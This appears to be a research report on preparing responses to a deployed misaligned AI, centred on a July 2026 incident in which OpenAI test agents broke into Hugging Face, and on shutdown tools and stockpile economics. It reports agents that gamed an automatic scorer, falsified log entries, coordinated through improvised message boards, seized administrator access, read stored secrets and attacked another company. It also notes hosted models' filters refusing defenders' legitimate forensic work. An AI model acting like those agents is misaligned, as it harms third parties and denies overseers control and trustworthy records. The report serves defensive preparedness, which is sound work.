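# What could be prepared in advance to respond to a deployed misaligned AI

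## What a deployed misaligned AI is and what a response has to do

Incident response for artificial intelligence (AI) is the work of finding an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people who run it, stopping it, removing whatever it left behind and repairing the damage. The field is young, and most AI safety research is instead about training systems to behave as intended and testing them before release. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) found very little on what to do once prevention has failed, and the most relevant work was less than a year old. The field's vocabulary comes mostly from computer security, where companies and governments have dealt with break-ins by human attackers for decades.

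### Misalignment, deployment and loss of control

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and operators did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes two ways this happens. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were right, but did not make the answers right more often. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A capable system with either fault could do a lot of harm, even though neither fault involves anything like malice.

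An AI is deployed if it runs where its actions can affect systems or people outside a closed test, whether or not it has been released to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers use models inside their own organisations, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. Staff may use versions built to comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training other models, which no customer-facing chatbot can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that such use is growing and that outsiders have little oversight of it. Responders therefore can't rely on complaints from customers or journalists to reveal problems with the copies that have the widest access.

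Loss of control is a narrower and more serious idea. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more general-purpose AI systems acting "outside of anyone's control, with regaining control being either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people cede control as well as cases where an AI undermines it. Gruetzemacher prefers the first wording because it separates two kinds of work. If regaining control is extremely costly, someone needs a plan for doing it. If it is impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only worthwhile work is to change conditions beforehand so that regaining control would be costly rather than impossible.

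There is no generally agreed definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and proposed three degrees: deviations that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" losses that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and "strict" losses that are permanent, such as human extinction. The vagueness makes it harder to decide when to respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

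Experts also disagree about how likely the grave cases are. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates their plausibility as weak but recommends continued monitoring. But a deployed misaligned AI can do damage while its operators are still able to switch it off, if they notice the problem, and preparing for that does not require taking a position on the risk of extinction.

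### What there is to switch off

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called the weights. Loading the weights onto suitable chips produces a running copy, and a developer normally runs many copies from the same file at once, each doing different work. Stopping one copy doesn't affect the file or the other copies, and deleting the file doesn't stop copies that are already running or remove duplicates of the file stored elsewhere. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a developer that publishes the weights (making it an open-weight model) cannot recall them.

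An agent is a model connected to tools. A program carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a web page or editing a file, and returns the results so the model can choose its next step. To do useful work, agents often hold credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give a person or program access to a system. A stolen credential still works after the agent that took it has stopped.

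The chips sit in data centres. Some belong to AI developers, and many belong to compute providers, the companies that own or rent out the machines on which models run. So at least two parties might be able to shut down the machines, and which of them can do so depends on where the copies of the AI are.

### Four situations

The easiest case is a faulty model that customers use over the internet and whose weights only the developer has. The developer can stop serving the model or replace it with an earlier version (a rollback). If the developer rents its chips, the compute provider can also shut the model down. Customers lose the service for a while. Gruetzemacher puts events of this size in the lowest of three response classes, which requires shutting down at most a single data centre.

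A response is harder when agents act on outside systems while still running on the developer's machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this happened in July 2026, when the company's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The developer can halt every copy but has no authority to act inside the other organisation's computers. The other organisation can cancel credentials and rebuild its servers, but it cannot halt the agents and may not know at first whose they are. The response therefore needs both organisations, and either may be the first to notice the problem. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself.

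In the third situation, copies run on computers that the developer does not control. A thief may have taken the weights, or an agent may have copied them out. Copies of an open-weight model normally run this way. The developer cannot shut these copies down, but whoever operates the machines can. A compute provider can close an account, and the owner of a private server can unplug it. They first have to discover the rogue copy, which from outside may look much like any other customer's workload. The developer can only contribute information about how the model behaves and which credentials it may hold. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail altogether if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

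Copies spread over many countries are the hardest to stop, because nobody can shut them all down. Each government can give orders to the providers on its own territory, and one surviving copy in a place that does not cooperate may be enough to restart the others. Gruetzemacher expects such a case to need either international coordination or action that violates other states' sovereignty. It might also need less targeted measures. Gruetzemacher lists five things that an AI operating at global scale would depend on: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. The list runs roughly from the least to the most collateral damage if people shut them down. Cutting the power, for example, could kill people who depend on medical equipment.

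An incident can move from one of these situations to the next while people are still arguing about which one they are in.

### The stages of a response

The usual template is the cycle in the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in 2012 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review that feeds into the next round of preparation. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that guide. Nelson and colleagues explain that the old cycle suited a time when incidents were rare and usually over within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. Their version has six continuous functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and gives company leadership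 and cloud providers a larger role. They also tell organisations to use whichever model suits them. The older names are still useful for AI incidents because they separate containment from eradication. Gruetzemacher's sequence for AI is detection, verification, containment, eradication and recovery.

**Detection** means noticing signs that something is wrong. The 2012 guide suggests that this may be the hardest task, because an organisation can receive thousands or even millions of alerts a day and most of them mean nothing. AI makes detection harder because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour before release is weak evidence about behaviour afterwards.

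**Verification** establishes whether the alert is real and how far the problem extends. A crashed server or an altered file can result from an ordinary human mistake. With an AI system, responders also need to know which version of the model is involved, how many copies are running, what credentials they hold, and whether a person told the system to do what it did. NIST advises that the right action is often the same whatever the cause. That holds well enough for the next stage, where the aim is only to stop the damage, but not for eradication, because a malicious employee and a badly trained model require different remedies.

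**Containment** stops the system from acting or spreading further. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists four steps for agents: revoke their credentials, block outgoing network traffic, freeze the queue of waiting tasks, and save a snapshot of the machines they were using, along with logs and the agents' stored memory. The snapshot is easy to forget, but a team that wipes everything before taking one may never learn what else the agent touched. NIST warns that leaving an intruder active to study it is dangerous, since it may break into more systems in the meantime. It also warns that disconnecting a system can do harm, because a malicious program that checks in regularly with another machine may start destroying data when the checks fail.

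**Eradication** removes every running copy, stolen credential and hidden means of return. This is the stage where responding to a misaligned AI differs most from ordinary computer security. In a normal break-in, the attacker is an outsider, and the defenders succeed by shutting them out. A misaligned AI may be the defenders' own product, so they can repair every weakness it exploited and still have its weights. Any new copy started from those weights will have the same tendencies.

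**Recovery** brings services back once it is safe. Administrators restore clean backups, change passwords and watch the systems more closely. Gruetzemacher suggests machines first return in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis. A rollback helps only if the earlier model lacks the fault, so someone has to check that model for it.

An invented case shows why the order matters. Suppose a firm runs an AI agent on ten servers. Without being told to, the agent has left a program on an eleventh machine, used for backups, that starts a new copy of the agent whenever none is running on the ten. On Monday the staff notice strange data transfers, cut the network links between all the machines and shut the agent down. The transfers stop, and on Tuesday the staff reconnect everything. The program then starts a new copy of the agent, and by the afternoon the transfers have resumed. The firm has lost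 a day of service and still has the problem it had on Monday. If the staff had spent that day searching the backup machine, deleting the program and changing the passwords, they could have reconnected safely, provided that the search had found everything.

Gruetzemacher likewise argues, in general terms, that lifting containment before the threat is gone returns conditions to roughly what they were before. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when trouble returned within days of a partial repair because the test runs had resumed. One way to avoid this is never to lift containment, and recovery can begin even while a contained system survives somewhere. But people would have to live without whatever they had switched off, and Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage were already close to existential.

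### Preparing before the facts are known

Epidemic planners also have to spend money before they know which disease is coming, and three of their ideas apply to AI. A stockpile is a store of ready-to-use countermeasures against a known threat, such as smallpox vaccine. A platform is a general method, together with the staff and facilities to apply it, that people can adapt quickly to a new threat, as vaccine makers adapted mRNA technology to COVID-19. A response timeline is a target, set in advance, for how long each stage from detection to recovery may take.

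It seems possible for a developer to prepare and test a way of halting its own machines in advance, since it already knows where they are. The search of the backup machine does not seem like something it could have prepared, because nobody could have known beforehand what the agent would leave there. Most proposed tools fall between these two cases. Which of them can developers, compute providers and governments build ahead of time, and which depend on facts that nobody will know until the incident happens, such as where the copies are and what they have already taken?

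## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what was ready and what was improvised

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own machines reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies have published dated accounts of their responses, with some events timed to the minute. These accounts make it possible to check which tools the companies had ready and which they improvised.

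The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack vulnerable software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company wanted to find the upper limit of its models' hacking ability. It therefore ran the agents without the safeguards that customers get, such as filters against dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. About 95% of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, but with the same safeguards removed. Although none of the agents was running as a customer product, they were deployed in the sense that matters for a response, because their actions affected another company's systems.

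No model has solved 198 of the tasks, and some of them may be impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and began leaving each other messages on an internal software service that OpenAI had not meant for messaging. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation organisation METR wrote with the safety group Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that their cheating would pass.

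The agents ran commands on 41 of the worker processes that handle Hugging Face's data and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the immediate consequences limited but points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

### The response by date

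The first warning came in late May. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were exchanging messages through the software service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. With hindsight this looks like the worst decision of the response. The staff had detected and largely verified the problem two weeks before the break-in, and pausing an internal test would have caused little disruption. OpenAI does not give their reasons. The alert may have looked harmless because a hacking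 test would be expected to produce strange network activity.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running within hours. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the software's developer. By the standards of ordinary computer security, this response was quick and orderly. But the evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet again by a different route. OpenAI had wiped the messages and closed the hole but had not changed the research model, which had trained while the earlier message board was open. Agents running on that model built a new board the same day.

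The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face locked the agents out on the 13th, after the attack had already faded. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped simultaneously, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but does not know what it was. The biggest single reduction in the attack may therefore not have resulted from anyone's response.

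Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it, and Booth reports that the company had gone to the police before it found out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised a third alert, about odd account activity around the same research service. Responders began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later. (OpenAI's summary dates the first containment to 20 July, but its table of events lists this step under 19 July.) In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning.

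The two investigations connected on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI's responders had found among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its clean-up. Both companies' evidence also included one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI discovered its responsibility through this request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) stresses that OpenAI remained unaware for about a week after the breach, during which its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

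That same day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from launching and cut the research environment's outgoing network access. It publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down the work running on the research model's family and locked the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff found another version from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut it down too.

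| From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| First alert, 27 June | Responders begin stopping test runs, 19 July | 22 days |
| Responders open a security incident, 5 July, 19:50 | Rebuilt service comes online, 6 July, 01:16 | 5 h 26 min |
| Rebuilt service comes online | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July, 00:06 | 46 h 50 min |
| Agents reach the internet again | Agents first obtain internal Hugging Face data, 11 July, 04:38 | 3 days 4 h 32 min |
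| Agents first obtain internal data | Hugging Face locks the agents out, 13 July | about 2 days |
| Agents first obtain internal data | OpenAI links the breach to its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| Third alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping test runs, 17:37 | 5 h 34 min |
| Third alert | OpenAI has shut down the model family, 23 July | 4 days |
| Third alert | OpenAI shuts down the stray version, 29 July | 10 days |

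All times are UTC. All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a Saturday or Sunday, and most of the break-in also happened on those days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### What existed, what went unused and what people improvised

Most of the useful early work relied on ordinary security tools. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three times, and its staff already knew how to take a server offline, save its storage and revoke credentials. Hugging Face's detection system, which used language models to separate security signals from the daily noise, flagged the intrusion. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying this was hard because the steps that succeeded were hidden among thousands of failed attempts.

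These tools led OpenAI's staff to a compromised server, which they repaired, but they did not treat the agents as the problem until two weeks later. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. That mistake is easy to make when the alert goes to the security team but not to the people who study model behaviour.

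OpenAI also had several ways to stop the attack but did not use them. The simplest was to halt the run on 27 June. It could also have monitored the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons through a task. OpenAI already had software for this, but ran it mostly on its staff's coding agents rather than on research tests. It could also have applied the safeguards it used on its products. In tests on the same kind of task after the incident, OpenAI found that its production setup could make models over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

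OpenAI left the product safeguards off on purpose, because a test of maximum hacking ability reveals little if a filter blocks the hacking. A monitor that only watches and raises an alarm would not interfere with the measurement, so its absence is harder to excuse. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now runs would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the next incident will be a harder test. An earlier page also helps little if the person who receives it lets the run continue, and OpenAI had already had fourteen days' warning in June.

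Responders improvised much of their work on 20 July because nobody could have scripted it in advance. They disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding a whole cluster of machines. This was necessary because other agents could use what the first group had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had found access material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator control, which stopping the first group would not have prevented.

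Other improvised steps look much more like things that OpenAI could have prepared. It had no quick way to stop one kind of test everywhere in the company. It needed ten days to find the last version of the research model, even though it controlled the machines, which should make copies easiest to find. Neither company had a way to identify the other party. Hugging Face did not know who owned the attacker it had detected, and OpenAI, which had seen its agents misbehaving, did not at first know whom they had attacked. The two companies were already talking on 17 July, but they connected the cases only three days later, through a lucky overlap of credentials.

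### Refused requests

Hugging Face also had not foreseen that AI providers' safety filters would block requests to analyze the attack. It had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, far too many to reconstruct by hand, so its staff first sent the material to leading commercial models. The filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and they could not distinguish someone investigating a break-in from someone attempting one.

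Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines so that the credentials in the log never left the company. Staff used the model to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, in hours rather than the usual days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need it. It adds that this is not an argument against safety filters on hosted models, and that it has shared its experience with the providers.

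The advice seems sound, but it may be easier for Hugging Face to follow than for most organizations, because it is an AI company with chips and with staff who could set up a large model during an emergency. A hospital or a water utility would probably need someone else to keep such a model ready for it, or a standing arrangement with a provider to lift the filters for verified responders.

The outside investigators had that kind of help. METR's team worked on OpenAI's premises, and at first the filters blocked it too. OpenAI then gave the team access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters, which METR calls crucial. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). Over six days the team used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. An agent collective of this size leaves more evidence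 than people can read, so anyone planning for the next one should also budget for analyzing that evidence.

### What the independent investigation adds

METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents behaved and reasoned, and several of their findings matter to responders. Greenblatt (2026) states in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the two organizations' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, its investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI's own account is therefore the only source on the quality of its response, except where Hugging Face's account overlaps with it.

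Agents worked out how to make the log show one command and its result while a different command ran. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts it studied, about 7%. All of them were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but cannot rule it out. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. In either case, responders need at least one log that the agents cannot change, and it has to be in place before the incident starts.

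METR analysed a copy of the message board from 20 July, but by 19 July agents had administrator access to the machines that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that agents edited the board in a way that would matter, partly because the attempts it saw had failed, but it had no transcripts from the later period to check this against.

METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as missing a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. METR found no case of deliberate deception but says it might not have noticed one. It also says the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Hugging Face's improvised choice of an unrelated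 model avoided this conflict of interest, although the company could not have known that at the time.

METR's transcripts also show how three agents reacted when Hugging Face revoked their access. One considered making a new credential and then waited. Another took the error for an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. A third posted on the message board that the credential no longer worked. None of the three found another way in. This is mildly encouraging evidence that revoking credentials can help contain agents, but it comes from only three agents, which had already lost their coordinators.

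The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented experiments to find out what would have made it stop. A developer could plan for both containment and investigation by keeping one isolated copy for investigators to study.

### What OpenAI changed

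OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models. The monitors look for signs such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.

A second 30-minute limit applies after a page. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within that time that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the staff on call confirmed that the activity was real but judged that it could go on. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it.

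Under the rule, the teams would have paused the runs by 13:03 UTC on 19 July, even if the notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, so the rule would have prevented that loss if it had applied and people had followed it. However, OpenAI describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, and the alerts in June and July came from security tools. Whether the rule would have applied depends on whether OpenAI treats both kinds of alert the same way.

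Several other measures were still unfinished when OpenAI published its technical report in August. It was working on a system to terminate a test automatically if the person paged does not respond. It was also developing tools to find and halt tests across the whole company by type of workload, agent or task, which responders lacked on 19 July. OpenAI was also adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The procedure will set out which teams must take part and who may decide to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. It will also define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which responders saw in June.

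The decision rights would probably have mattered more in this incident than the halting tools. OpenAI could have stopped a single test run in June without any new software. In July, its own staff restarted the tests before anyone had asked what the agents were trying to do.

OpenAI has since introduced some of the monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported on 18 November that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the additional computing this requires at 20% during development.

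### Similar incidents elsewhere

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed tests in which their models got into the systems of real organisations, according to eWeek. METR mentions that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. It also points to an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

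## The case for building shutdown tools in advance

In July 2026 OpenAI's staff could replace a compromised server within hours because they already had the tools, but they had no quick way to halt one kind of test across the whole company. The case for building shutdown tools in advance is that writing and testing one may take weeks, and during an incident people may have only hours. Engineers can also safely try out most shutdown tools on an ordinary day and fix any faults.

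Public health agencies have followed the same reasoning for decades by stockpiling medicines for emergencies that may never come. Their experience helps show which countermeasures are suitable for stockpiling, and how governments can spend billions on one without knowing whether it works.

### What suits storage

The US government created a national stockpile of medicines in 1999, mainly because it feared attacks with anthrax, smallpox and similar agents, and renamed it the Strategic National Stockpile in 2003. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) runs it. ASPR's *Inventory Overview* lists antibiotics, antivirals, vaccines, nerve agent antidotes, treatments for radiation exposure, ventilators and protective equipment, many of which are not sold commercially. The Council on Foreign Relations values the inventory at over $8 billion. According to the government's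 auditor, GAO, the health department committed nearly $5 billion to such purchases between 2015 and 2021, excluding COVID-19 funding, and most of it went toward anthrax and smallpox. According to ASPR's *Stockpile Responses*, the stockpile has supported the response to more than 65 emergencies, including floods.

Smallpox vaccine is close to ideal for stockpiling. Planners know exactly which disease it is for. It also keeps well, and the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) notes that the stockpile still holds frozen vaccine from 1956 and 1957. Because smallpox develops slowly, the vaccine can still work after exposure. The Virginia Department of Health's *What is the smallpox vaccine?* advises that vaccination within three days of exposure prevents or greatly lessens the illness in most people, so health workers can wait for the first cases and vaccinate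 the people around them. Nobody can make the vaccine quickly, because production capacity is small and the raw materials may be scarce. *Strategic National Stockpile Smallpox Medical Countermeasures Overview* (Adams, 2023) reports that the stockpile has enough vaccine for the entire US population, with kits for 10,000 people each, and that shipping begins within eight hours of an order.

Even this stockpile has weaknesses. The newer vaccines can't be tested against smallpox itself because nobody has the disease any more, and the 1950s doses would need potency testing before use. When mpox, a related but less lethal virus, spread in 2022, demand rose for the vaccine with the fewest side effects, which the stockpile held in smaller quantities than the older types.

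Shutdown tools can be prepared before anyone knows what a misaligned AI will try to do, because developers already know what it needs to operate: chips, electricity, a network connection and usually some credentials. A tool that takes one of these away should work whatever the AI's aims are, much as smallpox vaccine works wherever the outbreak starts. This is the main reason to think that shutdown tools belong in a stockpile and repairs for a particular model's fault do not.

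### The dispute over influenza antivirals

Oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, shows how a stockpile can go wrong. In 2003 a strain of bird flu began infecting more people, and it killed over half of those known to have caught it. Countries stockpiled the drug because it could be ready at the start of a pandemic, before there was a vaccine. The National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial info and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013) records that the UK bought nearly 40 million units for £424 million between 2006-07 and 2012-13. Hurt and Kelly (2016), in *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, put worldwide spending since 2005 in the billions of dollars.

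Governments bought the drug to prevent deaths, but the trials had mostly enrolled healthy people with ordinary flu and showed that it shortened symptoms by up to a day. Reviewers from the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, fought for four and a half years to see the complete trial data. They concluded that England's health department had wasted more than £500 million and should not replace the drugs when they expired (Torjesen, 2014, *Cochrane review questions effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors*). Hurt and Kelly objected that results from mild illness should not decide policy for severe illness. They supported stockpiling because, in observational studies of hospital patients, those who got the drug within two days of falling ill had about half the risk of death.

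They also thought that nobody could ethically run a trial that withheld the drug from severely ill patients. REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care, has since withheld it from some. Burrell, Webb and Cheng, in *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer*, report that about 20% of critically ill patients who received oseltamivir died within 90 days, compared with about 14% of those who received no antiviral. The SGEM (2026), an emergency medicine podcast, reviewed the final figures for 442 patients. It accepts that the drug showed no benefit but is less sure how much harm it did, because the patients who got it were sicker to begin with, doctors knew who was getting it, and 42% of all the patients had already taken a dose before being assigned to a group.

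The result does not settle whether the drug helps patients outside intensive care, and its benefit to those in intensive care is still disputed. RECOVERY (2026), a second large trial, will keep enrolling critically ill patients, according to a July announcement. *Summary of WHO clinical practice guidelines for influenza* conditionally recommends the drug for severe illness. About twenty years after governments made the first big purchases, doctors still disagree about whether the stock would save the people it was bought for.

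Both sides of the debate over the flu drug accepted that a terrible pandemic was possible, but they disagreed about whether the drug would work in severe cases, because nearly all the good evidence came from mild ones. A developer that has only ever shut down cooperative models similarly lacks good evidence that its tools would work on a model that resists. Unlike the flu planners, it can get that evidence without withholding treatment from anyone, by instructing a test model to resist shutdown in a closed environment.

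### When holding a tool pays

Suppose that keeping a tool ready costs c a year, including upkeep, testing and staff. Let p be the chance that someone needs the tool in a given year, s the chance that it then works, and L the loss that it averts if it works. In most years nobody needs it and it averts nothing. In a fraction p × (1 − s) of years somebody needs it and it fails, which also averts nothing. In the remaining fraction, p × s, it averts L. The average loss averted per year is therefore p × s × L, and holding the tool pays when

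p × s × L > c.

L must count only the damage that a tool prepared in advance would prevent and an improvised one would not. If an engineer could write the tool in ten minutes during the incident, L is small and there is little point in storing the tool. If writing it would take three days and the damage would be over in one, L is nearly all of the damage.

*Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions* (Watson, Chen and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of reasoning to the British stockpile of flu drugs, over its ten-year shelf life instead of a single year. It put the cost at £560 million and the chance of a pandemic in those ten years at about 39%. It started from the 17% reduction in deaths reported in the hospital studies and lowered it to 11% after five reviewers judged how biased those studies were likely to be. On average, the stockpile's benefits exceeded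 its cost by £444 million, but this gain came entirely from rare, severe pandemics. There was a 77% chance that the stockpile would lose money, and in the median case it lost the full £560 million.

The stockpile was also worth its cost only if at least 56% of hospitalised patients received the drug. If the drug cut deaths by less than about 6%, the stockpile was not worth its cost even if every hospitalised patient received it. If the 2026 trial result held for hospital patients in general, s would be zero or negative, and the stockpile would not be worth buying however likely a pandemic was.

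The numbers in this example are invented. A firm runs AI agents that handle other companies' accounts. It estimates that there is a 5% chance each year of an incident in which it must halt all of them at once, and that a ready-made shutdown tool would work 60% of the time, saving $20 million when it did. The expected savings are $600,000 a year, so the firm should have the tool if it costs $250,000 a year to maintain. The tool will still probably look like a waste, because there is a 60% chance that the firm will spend $2.5 million over ten years without using it once. Even a fairly unreliable tool can be worth keeping, since this one would break even if it worked one time in four.

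Nobody knows p, the yearly probability of an incident. Flu planners could estimate a risk of 3–4% a year from the pandemics since 1889, but there is no such record for AI incidents, and the systems change too fast for one to tell us much. The firm can partly get around this by using the rule to work out how rare incidents would have to be before the tool was no longer worth its cost. In this example, the threshold is about one incident every 48 years, so a firm that expects them more often can justify building the tool without a better estimate of p.

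### From a single session to the chip

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch can turn them off. The shutdown tools that exist or could exist form a series, each with wider reach than the last.

| Tool | Who operates it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a session or account | The firm using the agent, or the developer | That agent's work, or all work under the account | Programs the agent has already started elsewhere |
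| Revoking credentials | Whoever issued them | Access to the services they open | The agent, and any credentials nobody knows it has |
| Rollback | The developer | The faulty version, for every customer | Copies outside the developer's service |
| Locking down weights | The developer | New copies from the developer's own files | Copies already running, and duplicates elsewhere |
| Suspension by the compute provider | The provider | Everything the customer runs there | Copies at other providers |
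| Cutting power to a data centre | The operator of the site | Every machine in the building | Copies in other buildings |
| Chips that need renewed authorisation | Whoever issues the authorisations | Every chip whose authorisation lapses | Chips without the mechanism |

Gruetzemacher calls some of these tools circuit-breakers, comparing them to the automatic halts on stock exchanges and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors, and argues that developers and governments can build them now with little political difficulty. They work best for accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise, because breaking the links between the agents ends the process. An AI that adapts to its opponents calls for a planned series of escalating measures instead, and governments would need to decide beforehand who may authorise them. This leaves open whether the law should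 require companies to keep shutdown tools, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that official Chinese guidelines already call on AI providers to prepare before an emergency.

**Sessions, accounts and credentials.** Companies can already buy tools at this level. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. MuleSoft says the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product. A buyer can test in an afternoon whether the halt stops an agent that isn't resisting, by starting a harmless agent, letting it launch some background tasks, ordering the halt and looking for anything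 still running. To test revocation, staff can cancel a dummy credential and measure how long each server takes to refuse it. Companies that regularly replace their passwords and keys already practice revocation, and they find out which systems break when a key stops working.

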